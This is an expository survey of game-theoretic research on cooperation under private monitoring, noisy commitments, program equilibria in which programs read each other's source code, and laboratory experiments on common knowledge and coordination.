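Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, found the first way to sustain nearly full cooperation with private records. Before round 1, each agent secretly chooses at random between the grim trigger and permanent defection. This gives agents a reason to believe a "defect" entry, because permanent defection, though unlikely, is a more plausible explanation for it than a 1% error.

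The agents will randomise only if the odds leave each of them indifferent between the two strategies. Here, that requires each agent to choose the grim trigger with probability 0.70, the threshold. Using Bhaskar and Obara's formulas, A's beliefs then change with its log as follows.

| What A has recorded after cooperating | Chance that B will cooperate next | A's later earnings from the grim trigger | A's later earnings from permanent defection |
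|---|---|---|---|
| No randomising: "defect" in round 1 | 99% | 2.41 | 1.99 |
| Randomising: "cooperate" in round 1 | 98.6% | 2.39 | 1.98 |
| Randomising: "defect" in round 1 | 2.3% | −0.93 | 0.05 |
| Randomising: "defect" after many rounds of "cooperate" | 49% | 0.69 | 0.99 |

(Earnings from the grim trigger assume that A disregards any "defect" entry it already has.)

In the last row, A should punish B even after a long run of cooperation. Sekiguchi explains that the new entry has two likely causes. Either it is an error in A's log, or B's log had an error one round earlier and B is now punishing A for it. The two are about equally likely, so A is only about 49% sure that B is still cooperating, which is below the 70% A needs to keep cooperating.

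With these numbers, both agents cooperate in the first round only 49% of the time, and each averages 0.56 a round, compared with 1 for permanent cooperation. Less patient agents do better. They must be surer of their partner before cooperating, so a smaller chance that the partner will always defect is enough to make them indifferent between the grim trigger and permanent defection. If the chance of another round were 0.52, each would choose the grim trigger 96% of the time and average 0.93 a round.

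Agents can imitate this impatience by starting afresh from time to time. Suppose both agents see a random draw after each round and, with probability 0.13, the result is a signal to forget the past and randomise again. Each spell of play then has a 0.6 × 0.87 ≈ 0.52 chance of continuing after each round, and the average rises to 0.93. Because the draw is public, this remedy still needs a little common knowledge. Agents that can only count rounds can instead run several separate games in rotation, if they are patient enough. With a 0.9 chance of another round, they can run six, with rounds 1, 7, 13 and so on belonging to the first game. Each game then has a 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 chance of continuing from one of its rounds to the next, and the average is 0.87.

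Sekiguchi's original proof covered only some prisoner's dilemmas, and Bhaskar and Obara extended it to all of them. Errors have to be rare, and the agents need to know how rare in order to find the right odds. They must also be exactly indifferent in round 1, though not afterwards. This requirement is less artificial than it sounds, because Bhaskar has shown that if each agent's payoffs vary slightly in ways the other can't see, the agents needn't randomise. Each can follow its own strict preference, and its choices will look random to its partner.

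### Records that nearly agree

The grim trigger fails because A can infer almost nothing about B's log from its own "defect" entry. Agents that read the same source at slightly different times may be in a better position. *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) studies agents whose entries nearly always match. In the terms used for approximate common knowledge, "both have recorded this entry" is then evident p-belief for a p close to 1, whatever the entry is. With independent logs and both agents cooperating, this holds for "cooperate" entries but not for "defect" entries.

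Suppose A is 99% sure, whatever it records, that B has recorded the same, and the chance of another round is 90%. Entries are now either good or bad. They are good 95% of the time when both agents cooperate, 40% when only one does, and 20% when neither does. If A records a bad entry in round 1, A is nearly certain that B has recorded one too, so A should punish.

The problem arises later, if A is punishing and then records several good entries in a row. Since A is defecting, a good entry is twice as likely if B is cooperating as if B is punishing too. Each one therefore roughly doubles the odds that B missed the bad entry. After six of them, A thinks there is a 38% chance that B is still cooperating. With these numbers, A does better to cooperate again than to keep punishing if that chance is above 31%, so the grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium. Six good entries in a row are rare when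 both agents are defecting, at about 1 in 16,000, so an agent that kept punishing regardless would lose little on average.

If good entries were more likely when both agents defect than when only one does, the same run would make A more confident that B was punishing too. Mailath and Morris show that even then the grim trigger can fail if A's entries contain extra detail, because some kinds of good entry might suggest that B is cooperating, and a long enough run of those would convince A that it is.

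Agents can limit the effect of disagreements between their logs by responding only to the latest entry, cooperating after a good one and defecting after a bad one. A disagreement then affects behaviour for only one round. After a good entry, cooperating lowers A's payoff by 1 now but adds about 1.5 to its later payoffs, because it makes the next entry more likely to be good. After a bad entry, cooperating adds only about 0.55 later, so A does better to defect. Both differences are large enough that A would still follow the rule with a 1% chance that the logs differ. If the logs always matched, this rule would give each agent 0.86 a round, compared with 0.69 for the grim trigger, under which one bad entry ends cooperation for good.

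Mailath and Morris prove that any strict equilibrium for public records survives when agents instead keep private records that nearly match, as long as behaviour depends only on a fixed number of recent entries (bounded recall). They also prove that a strict equilibrium fails under such private records if the entries are detailed enough, an early entry can affect behaviour indefinitely, and agents need only finitely many internal states to follow the equilibrium. Agents therefore coordinate more easily if they discard old entries on the same schedule than if their decisions keep depending on them.

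For some time, it was unclear how much cooperation bounded recall allows. Mailath and Morris offered a folk theorem in 2002 but acknowledge in their later paper that the strategy in its proof does not have bounded recall. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall*, which calls the proof "fundamentally flawed", gives results that can replace it. Its most general construction requires agents to keep track of the date, but this is unnecessary if they have enough actions to choose from.

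### Making beliefs irrelevant

In a different approach, an agent does not need to guess what is in its partner's log. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) defines an equilibrium as belief-free if each agent's strategy would still be optimal if the agent had read its partner's entire log.

Ely and Välimäki (1999) constructed such an equilibrium for the prisoner's dilemma. *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) uses a version in which an agent has two states, a cooperating state in which it cooperates and a punishing state in which it defects. In the cooperating state, it moves to the punishing state with probability f after a "defect" entry. In the punishing state, it moves back with probability h after a "cooperate" entry. Otherwise its state stays the same.

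The probabilities f and h must make the partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every round. Take the original game again, with independent errors of 1% and a 0.6 chance of another round. Let W be how much more A expects to earn if B starts the next round in the cooperating state rather than the punishing one.

- If B is cooperating, A gains 1 by defecting. This raises the chance that B records "defect" from 0.01 to 0.99, so A's expected later loss is 0.6 × 0.98 × f × W.
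- If B is punishing, A loses 1 by cooperating. This raises the chance that B records "cooperate" by the same 0.98, so A's expected later gain is 0.6 × 0.98 × h × W.

Both of these amounts must equal 1, so f and h are equal here. W also has to be consistent with them. When B is cooperating, A can earn 1 by cooperating, with a 0.01 chance that B records "defect" by mistake. When B is punishing, A can earn 0 by defecting, with a 0.01 chance that B records "cooperate" by mistake. Comparing the two gives

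W = 1 + 0.6 × (W − 0.01 × f × W − 0.01 × h × W).

The solution is W ≈ 2.45 and f = h ≈ 0.69. Each agent then averages 0.99 a round, far more than the 0.56 from randomising only at the start. The chance of another round needs to be only slightly above one half.

This equilibrium is simple and nearly efficient, but it is hard to rely on as a rule for software because each agent is merely indifferent between following it and deviating. If B punished and forgave slightly less often than 69% of the time, A would do better by always defecting. If B did both slightly more often, A would do better by always cooperating, and B could then exploit it. If both agents believe that the error rate is 1% when it is really 5%, the correct probability is 83%, so each will find its partner too lenient and do better by defecting. Heller describes belief-free equilibria as the type most commonly used in work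 on private monitoring, but finds that they do not withstand small changes in an opponent's behaviour. Bhaskar and Obara also suspect that they are less likely than Sekiguchi's equilibrium to survive small private differences in payoffs.

The probabilities also depend on patience. If the chance of another round rises from 0.6 to 0.9, f and h fall from 69% to 12%. In *Blackwell equilibria in repeated games*, Cavounidis, Takahashi and colleagues study which equilibria remain when strategies must be optimal at every sufficiently high level of patience. A folk theorem still holds under perfect monitoring, but with independent private records, the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect in every round. These constructions are therefore of little use to designers who don't know exactly how much their agents will value the future.

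Theorists who accept such fine tuning can prove far more. Ely and Välimäki's strategies yield a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma when agents are patient and their records accurate. Matsushima then proved one for independent records that are only slightly informative, by adding review phases in which agents judge each other on many entries at once. Ely and colleagues find that belief-free equilibria are too limited to give a folk theorem in most other games, so the prisoner's dilemma is apparently an exception. Hörner and Olszewski overcame this limit for almost perfect records by modifying the belief-free strategies. Sugaya later proved a folk theorem for nearly all two-player games in which records can contain enough different entries, without communication or shared random draws. Private records therefore don't make cooperation impossible in principle. These results are less useful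 as guides to design, since Iwasaki and colleagues describe the strategies behind the most general theorem as excessively complicated and suitable only for almost completely patient agents.

### Rebuilding a shared history

Agents that can talk have a more direct solution, which is to announce what they recorded after each round and base their behaviour only on the announcements. If everyone hears them, the history of announcements is common knowledge even though the logs are not. In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima used public reports of this kind to prove folk theorems for repeated games with private monitoring.

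The difficulty is getting agents to report honestly. Suppose A and B agree that if either announces "defect", both will defect for good. When A's log shows "defect" after round 1, A again knows this is an error. An honest report would end cooperation and leave A with 0 from then on, while a false report of "cooperate" would earn it about 2.4. A should therefore lie, for much the same reason it would not punish before.

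McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, explain that Kandori and Matsushima arrange later play so that an agent's report never affects its own payoff, which leaves it no reason to lie. If B reports that A defected, for example, later rounds might shift some of A's earnings to a third agent C and leave B's unchanged. The method requires at least three agents. For any two of them, the other agents' reports must also reveal whether one of the two has deviated and, if so, which one.

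Here too, honesty depends on exact indifference, so the slightest benefit from lying would undermine it. McLean and colleagues study stricter equilibria, in which an agent must lose at least some fixed amount if it deviates in its actions or misreports in a way that matters. These equilibria use the pattern across all the agents' reports, and a folk theorem still holds under certain conditions. Requiring a fixed margin can rule out the harshest punishments, and it only works if the records are correlated. If the records are independent and everyone's actions are predictable, A's entry doesn't help it predict the others' reports. Announcing "defect" then gains A the same amount whichever entry it has, so honesty can't be strictly better in both cases.

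Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, apply these ideas to firms that have promised to tell one another about security breaches. In their simplest example, each firm gains G from every other firm that discloses and loses L if it discloses itself. With ten firms, G = 1 and L = 5, each firm earns 4 if all disclose, but any firm can earn 5 more by staying silent. No firm can be sure that another's disclosures are complete. One solution is for an outside body to publish ratings of the firms, which may be wrong but are seen by every firm. The other is a platform where firms report whether they think the others are complying. Naghizadeh and Liu show that either can support disclosure among patient firms, using Kandori and Matsushima's theorem for the platform.

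For software agents, a rating service or shared reporting channel is easier to build than a precisely tuned randomising strategy. But the theorems assume that every report reaches everyone. If reports can get lost, as messages can in the coordinated attack problem, agents may have different histories of reports, which would make monitoring private again.

### Large groups

In a large group, one agent's defection may be too small to notice. Pai and colleagues make this precise with differential privacy, a condition computer scientists devised to protect individuals in databases. When monitoring satisfies this condition, a change in one agent's action can barely alter the probability of any pattern of signals.

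Suppose one agent's action can change any such probability by at most 0.1% of its value. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 a round and the chance of another round is always 0.9, an agent can expect at most 9 in total from later rounds. Its action now can therefore change its expected future payoff by at most about 0.009, so no threat or reward can persuade it to give up more than that today. Pai and colleagues prove that, at any fixed level of patience, play in every round must then be close to an equilibrium of the one-round game. This is true even when monitoring is public. For example, 100,000 agents might all see the same count of how many cooperated, with a typical error of 1,000. The count is accurate to within about 1% but reveals almost nothing about any one agent.

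Large groups can still cooperate if agents monitor each other individually. Obara (1999) shows that Sekiguchi's mixture of the grim trigger and permanent defection can be almost efficient with many players, provided that monitoring is almost perfect. Cooperation also depends on who monitors whom. Sekiguchi considers a ring of traders in which each receives goods from the next and sees only their quality. A trader who cheats is not punished until distrust has spread round the ring, so the traders must be patient enough to care about a delayed punishment. If cheating raises a trader's payoff in a round from 1 to 2, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, Sekiguchi's equilibrium requires the chance of another round to be above 0.71 with three traders, 0.93 with ten and 0.993 with a hundred.

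## Commitments and source code that others see imperfectly

An agent's log of its partner's past actions is only indirect evidence of what the partner will do next. The partner can offer better evidence by acting first where others can see it, or by letting them read its source code. How useful this evidence is depends on how well the others can see it, and sometimes on what each agent believes the others can see.

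### Moving first when the view is noisy

Suppose A and B now work for rival delivery firms that are entering the same district. A sends either a large or a moderate fleet, and B either sends a full fleet or holds some vans back. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, study a game with these payoffs (A's first, in units of 0.80 German marks):

| | B holds back | B sends a full fleet |
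|---|---|---|
| A sends a large fleet | 6, 3 | 2, 1 |
| A sends a moderate fleet | 8, 4 | 4, 6 |

If the agents choose at the same time, A sends a moderate fleet, which is better for it whatever B does. B's best choice is then a full fleet, so A gets 4. If A goes first and B can see A's choice, A should send the large fleet. B's best reply is then to hold back, and A gets 6.

Now suppose B has a 1% chance of seeing the wrong fleet. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first, as long as the agents don't randomise. If A is certain to send the large fleet, B can predict this, so B should treat a report of a moderate fleet as an error and hold back anyway. But if B holds back whatever it sees, A does better to send the moderate fleet and collect 8. In the only remaining equilibrium, A sends a moderate fleet,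 and B ignores its reports and sends a full one. The grim trigger fails with private logs for the same reason.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on ruling out randomisation. Suppose A sends the large fleet 99% of the time and the moderate one 1% of the time. A report of "large" is then almost certainly right, so B holds back. A report of "moderate" is equally likely to be right or wrong, so B is indifferent about whether to hold back. If B holds back after 49% of "moderate" reports, A is indifferent between the two fleets and earns 5.98 on average, almost as much as it would from a perfectly visible commitment.

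Van Damme and Hurkens also argue that rational players would select this equilibrium. But in it, A is only indifferent between its two fleets, whereas the equilibrium without randomisation is strict. In a third equilibrium, A sends the moderate fleet 99% of the time and gains almost nothing from going first. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion for games with more players. Small noise may destroy particular equilibria, but for almost all payoffs, the noisy game has equilibria close to at least one outcome that sequential reasoning supports in the noiseless game.

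Participants in Huck and Müller's experiment came close to the outcome that van Damme and Hurkens favour. By the fifth round with 1% noise, 19 of the 20 first movers committed themselves, and 18 of their partners gave way. Across all the noisy games, second movers who saw a report of a commitment gave way in all but 16 of 212 cases. They mostly treated the report as the action itself, and first movers learned to rely on this.

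An observation cost can reduce the value of commitment as much as noise can. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the leader, many standard games have the same equilibrium payoffs as if the leader's action were invisible. A follower that can predict the leader's move has no reason to pay to see it. However, *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that when the follower can choose how precise an observation to pay for, there is again an equilibrium with randomisation that preserves the full value of commitment.

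This problem is less serious for agents with common interests. If the follower always has a single best reply, the noisy game has the same equilibria without randomisation as the game in which both agents move at once. A's large fleet is not part of any such equilibrium, because A would rather send a moderate one if B is going to hold back. In the stag hunt between the original delivery agents, both switching is already an equilibrium when they move at once, so A can switch first and B can follow even if B's view is poor. But both keeping the old plan is also an equilibrium, whereas if B could see the first move perfectly, A would switch, knowing that B would follow.

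### Doubts about whether a move was visible

In Bagwell's model, the agents have common knowledge of how accurately B observes the other's move. In *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2021) study agents who are unsure whether one of them can see the other's move at all, or unsure what the other believes about this.

Suppose A chooses first in the stag hunt with M = 1 and L = 2. If it is common knowledge that B can see A's choice, A switches, because B will then switch too. Now suppose that B can't see A's choice and both agents know this, but B thinks A believes it is common knowledge that B can see it. B expects A to switch, so B switches. If A believes this about B, A should switch too, and if B believes that about A, so should B. The chain can continue to any number of levels of mutual belief that B can't see A's choice, and switching is still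 the only rational choice for both agents.

The chains of doubt in Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem could start from any action, but here a chain can start only from what an agent would do if its partner could see it. In a stag hunt, the agent would always take the risky action, so no chain leads to the safe one. Penta and Zuazo-Garin prove that if agents have common belief in one another's rationality, they choose the efficient equilibrium except under knife-edge beliefs about who can see what. One of these exceptions is common knowledge that no agent can see another's action, which most models of simultaneous choice assume.

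The result is different when agents want to coordinate but prefer different plans. If everyone knows that A cannot see B's move, perhaps because A moves first, then for almost all beliefs the agents end up with A's preferred plan, even if B cannot see A's move either. The economist David Kreps had noticed something like this among students, who settled on the first mover's preferred outcome more than 70% of the time even though the second mover could not see the first move. If either agent might be able to see the other's move, each still plays its part in either A's or B's preferred plan, but they may not follow the same plan.

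These theorems describe which beliefs lead to cooperation, not how often agents would hold them. Suppose A and B share a prior in which B can see A's choice with probability δ, and B knows whether it can. The earlier formula for common p-belief then still guarantees an equilibrium in which both agents keep the old plan at least 1 − 2δ of the time, or 90% if δ is 5%. A slight doubt about visibility can therefore support cooperation among agents with suitable beliefs, but a designer could not rely on it.

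### Programs that read each other's code

Source code can reveal more than a visible action does, because it shows how an agent will respond to its partner. Suppose the developers of two agents each submit a program that reads the other program's code before choosing an action. In a program equilibrium, neither developer could do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the text of its partner's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Moshe Tennenholtz made the idea well known in 2004, though *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it to 1984. With Skyrms's payoffs, two copies earn 3 each. A developer who submits any other program meets defection and earns at most 2, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

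This program doesn't have to analyze the code it reads, but it has to read every character. If one developer adds a space or a comment, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though the change doesn't affect how either one works.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program whose choice depends on what its partner's code does rather than how that code is written. The program searches for a formal proof, at most k characters long, that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no partner can exploit this program.

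Two copies cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is hard to predict because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require a proof that the other has a proof, and so on forever. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the copies would do, around 95% guessed that both would defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It states that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. From the code alone, it is easy to prove that if P has a short enough proof, P is true, because both programs would find the proof and cooperate. By the theorem, P itself is then provable. (Because the programs search only for proofs of limited length, they need a version of the theorem that Critch published in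 2019.)

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ is provable, then both programs cooperate".

1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Then the system can also prove that Ψ is provable, and combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. If there is such a proof, the programs find it and cooperate.
3. So if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what Ψ states, so the argument so far is a proof of Ψ.
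4. Since Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate.

Ψ resembles the fixed-point definition of common knowledge, which also replaces an endless chain with one finite statement about itself.

An extra comment in one program changes none of these steps. At most it makes the proof slightly longer. A single character can matter if it changes what the code does. Critch and colleagues also consider a version of their program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. Although this version sounds friendlier, two copies of it defect against each other by the same argument.

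In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of what happens when the two programs meet, for a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must choose opposite actions. No opponent can exploit the program that demands a proof of cooperation, so that program defects and the other cooperates.

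A proof-searching program therefore needs to see enough of its partner's code to work out what the partner does, and the code has to be clear enough for a proof of length k. If the code is tangled, the program may defect even though the partner would have cooperated. Programs with clear code can cooperate even if they use different methods. Oesterheld shows that three kinds of proof-searching program cooperate with one another and with a program that relies on simulation. None of them cooperates with the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

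### Simulation and shared randomness

The simulating program cooperates at once with a small probability, say 0.01. Otherwise it simulates its partner's program playing against it and copies the partner's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one of them stops and cooperates, after about 100 simulations on average. Each earlier simulation then copies that move, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects would earn only 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.02 against the simulating program.

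The obvious extension to three players fails. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation that doesn't stop starts two more. If each simulation stops with probability 0.01, the process has about a 99% chance of never ending. The programs can avoid this by sharing a source of random numbers, because all the simulations at a given depth can then stop together.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria*, prove a folk theorem for simulating programs that share randomness. They also show that without shared randomness, simulation cannot achieve everything that exact-copy programs can. Simulating programs work even when their partners are written differently, but to match exact-copy programs they need another shared observation, the random numbers.

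### Garbled code and undetected changes

These results assume that each program reads the code its partner is running. If a fault instead garbles one reading in a hundred, independently for each program, an exact-copy program that reads a garbled text defects, while its partner may still cooperate. With Skyrms's payoffs, each program still averages 2.99.

Doubt about what the partner has read doesn't spread here as it does in the electronic mail game, because the programs can't adjust to it. If a developer rewrote a program to guard against garbled readings, the partner would defect because the program was different, and the rewritten program would earn at most 2.

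The danger is greater if a developer can change a program unnoticed. Suppose A's developer substitutes a program that always defects, and B's program detects this with probability d. The new program earns 2d + 4(1 − d) on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. The substitution is therefore better for A whenever d is below one half.

Duclaux and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which a program can never detect such changes. In their model, a program receives a belief about its partner instead of the partner's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the partner might be. A "transparency map" determines which belief results from each program the partner's developer could submit. Under full transparency, the belief puts all the probability on the partner's actual program, while under no transparency it is the same whatever the partner is.

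A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its partner but takes any action the player likes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomises over programs, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game without programs. The partner's response depends only on what it sees, so a player can switch to its best action without changing that response. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium outcome is therefore mutual defection.

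This result still holds if B sees only how A's program behaves on a set of test inputs, because A's developer can make it behave differently on all other inputs. Tests can deter defection only if A's program cannot distinguish them from real encounters.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Between these extremes, Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria for a set of eight programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, four simulate their partner against simple opponents, and the other two are the proof-searching program and its mirror image. Two programs that cooperate get 2 each, and two that defect get 0. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner loses 1.

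With full transparency, some equilibria have full cooperation, others have mutual defection, and in one the programs both cooperate 11/18 of the time. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each developer submits the proof-searching program with probability at least 1/9, which protects more trusting programs from exploitation. For example, suppose developers choose the unconditional cooperator two-thirds of the time and the proof-searching program one-third of the time. A defector earns 3 against the cooperator and 0 against the proof-searching program, so it averages 2 and gains nothing by defecting.

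With partial transparency, each program works out what it would do against every partner it considers possible. It cooperates if the partners it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, a threshold Duclaux and colleagues call the program's caution. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that the signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so at a transparency of 0.48 the signal removes 1.44 bits.

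One family of signals makes two partners harder for a program to tell apart if they behave alike, and the other does so if their code is alike. The table gives the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution α | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
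| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation is also an equilibrium at 0.48. Programs with a caution of 1 need full transparency to cooperate fully. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium above the thresholds. But when Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful programs spread, every population at or above the threshold ended in full cooperation, and none below it did.

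The sharpness comes largely from the model's design. Once transparency and caution are set, the partner's program determines the belief a program receives, and that belief either meets the required α or doesn't. A tiny increase in transparency can therefore switch a program from certain defection to certain cooperation with a given partner.

The thresholds also involve an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. The outcomes of some pairings depend on whether a program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's search has failed, and the figures above assume that it cannot. If it can, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but for more cautious programs it also appears at some lower levels and not others, so there is no single threshold.

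This study tests partial observation, not doubt about who has observed what. The set of eight programs is common knowledge, and anyone who knows both programs and the transparency maps can work out exactly what each program will receive. But in a global game, each agent's signal contains a random error that the other agent cannot see. The study's thresholds therefore can't be used to estimate how much transparency programs would need if they might have received different reports about the same facts.

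### Cooperating with similar programs

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies a model with private errors of this kind. Each program sees only a number that indicates how different the two programs are. In the main example, each developer chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the number it sees is at or below the threshold. The number is the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

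Suppose A's threshold is 0.5 and B's is 0.75. The thresholds differ by 0.25, so A cooperates if its error is at most 0.25 and B cooperates if its error is at most 0.5. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate.

Whether this is an equilibrium depends on the payoffs. Suppose cooperating lowers a program's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by G. If A's developer lowers the threshold from 1 to 1 − x, A's probability of cooperating falls by 2x, both because its threshold is lower and because the measured difference is larger. This raises A's expected payoff by 2x. B's threshold hasn't changed, but B also sees a larger difference, so its probability of cooperating falls by x, which lowers A's expected payoff by Gx. A therefore gains nothing from the lower threshold if G is at least 2. Skyrms's payoffs, in which cooperating lowers a program's own payoff by 1 and raises its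 partner's by 2, are exactly on this boundary.

When G is above 2, any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is a strict equilibrium. The developers may also choose thresholds of 0 or less, in which case both programs always defect. They still have to coordinate on a threshold, but small mistakes do little harm. If one developer chooses 0.9 and the other chooses 1, their programs cooperate 80% and 90% of the time. Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would never cooperate if they had an equally trivial difference.

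Other kinds of noise can be more damaging. If G is 2 and the error has a single most likely value, with larger and smaller errors both possible, the developers must choose the same threshold, which can't exceed that value. With normally distributed errors, each program then cooperates at most half the time.

Neither program has access to the other's number. The developers fix the thresholds in advance, and a program cannot change its choice after receiving its number, so these private numbers don't lead to the successive doubts about each other that private errors cause in a global game. If a program could change its choice, it would defect whatever its number was, because the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

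The measure of difference also affects which outcomes are possible. With a suitable measure, a folk theorem like the one for repeated games holds even if the signal is only a 0 or a 1, which allows outcomes where one program cooperates more than the other. Under more natural measures, both programs cooperate equally often in the best equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. In every case the programs need a trustworthy signal, which might come from a mediator or from evidence that both were built from the same code.

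## Laboratory experiments with people

Rubinstein doubted that real players would follow his induction to the end, and experiments mostly support him. People are much more willing to take a joint risk after a public announcement than after private messages. But many take it with only one or two levels of mutual knowledge, and small private errors of the kind studied in global games hardly change their behavior.

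### Messengers and loudspeakers

*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on levels of knowledge. Online participants were paired as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work together, the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. Joint work paid more, but only if both chose it, so the game was a stag hunt.

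Participants learned in one of four ways that working together would pay. With private knowledge, they did not know what their partner knew. At the second level, they knew that their partner also knew that working together would pay. At the third, they also knew that their partner was aware that they knew it. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced it to both of them.

Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports that 1,033 people took part in four experiments. Thomas said in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15% of people chose joint work when they had private knowledge, about 50% when they had "shared knowledge" (the levels between private and common knowledge), and about 85% when they had common knowledge.

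Cooperation therefore fell in steps. The middle figure is surprisingly high, because a participant at the second level may be facing a partner who has only private knowledge, and only about 15% of such partners chose joint work. Unless they stood to lose very little from a failed attempt, half of the participants should not have taken that chance. They may not have considered the partner's position at all.

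Thomas also found that changing the payoffs left the 15% figure about the same, and Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, note that attempts to coordinate in this experiment did not vary with the payoffs. This is hard to explain if people compare their confidence with the threshold q, which depends only on payoffs. It fits better with Thomas and colleagues' explanation that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category and take it as permission to coordinate.

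Thomas and several of the same colleagues later studied bystanders, innuendo, charity and emotions such as embarrassment. Their review, *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (2019), concludes that people are highly sensitive to whether knowledge is common. Bolander and colleagues add that participants in some of these studies had trouble distinguishing the levels below common knowledge.

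A public signal could also prompt people to act without thinking about who knows what. Corals, for example, release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon, presumably without reasoning about one another. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, therefore asked people what the characters in a story would believe. In one story, either two neighbours see a car crash while gardening together, or one sees it and the other hears about it later from a roommate.

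De Freitas and colleagues gave 60 participants stories about neighbours and a crash. When the neighbours saw the crash together, participants were about as confident in attributing six layers of "she knows that he knows" (72.5 on a 100-point scale) as two (76.2). The researchers then described a belief with 18 layers, too many for anyone to follow, and asked whether a character had grounds for it. In the public version of the stories 63% said yes, compared with 23% when only one character knew about the other. A second study, which used cartoons, found a wider gap, with 89.5% for a public event and 17.5% for a private one. People seem to infer unlimited layers from a public event, though a minority also infer them from private ones. However, the participants only judged characters and had nothing to lose by being wrong.

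### Speculative attacks with public and private information

Economists have tested global games with a different kind of private information, in which everyone knows roughly the same thing. The main study is *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004). An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions with 15 participants each, most of them students in Frankfurt and Barcelona.

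The game imitates traders deciding whether to attack a currency. Option A paid a guaranteed amount, either 20 or 50 points. Option B paid Y points, a random number between 10 and 90, if enough people chose it, and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer people B needed. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y. In the other 12, each participant saw a private number within 10 points of Y.

Participants made ten such choices in each of 16 rounds. Nearly all soon settled on a cutoff, choosing B when the number they saw was above it and A when it was below. The table gives, for participants new to the game, the average value of Y above which B succeeded.

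| Certain payoff from A | People B needs when Y = 50 | Global-game prediction, private numbers | Observed, private numbers | Observed, everyone sees Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 of 15 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 8 of 15 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 5 of 15 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 8 of 15 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

With a certain payoff of 20, the groups with private numbers came within three points of the prediction. With 50, they took the risk 8 to 11 points earlier than predicted, at values of Y only slightly above what A would have paid them for certain. (The figures for the easier version, where B needs fewer people, come from only two sessions of each kind.)

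Making Y public lowered the cutoff by about 2.45 points on average, which made a successful joint risk about 3 percentage points more likely. Heinemann and colleagues found the cutoffs at least as predictable with public information as with private, even though theory allows many equilibria when everyone sees Y and behaviour could have varied widely from group to group.

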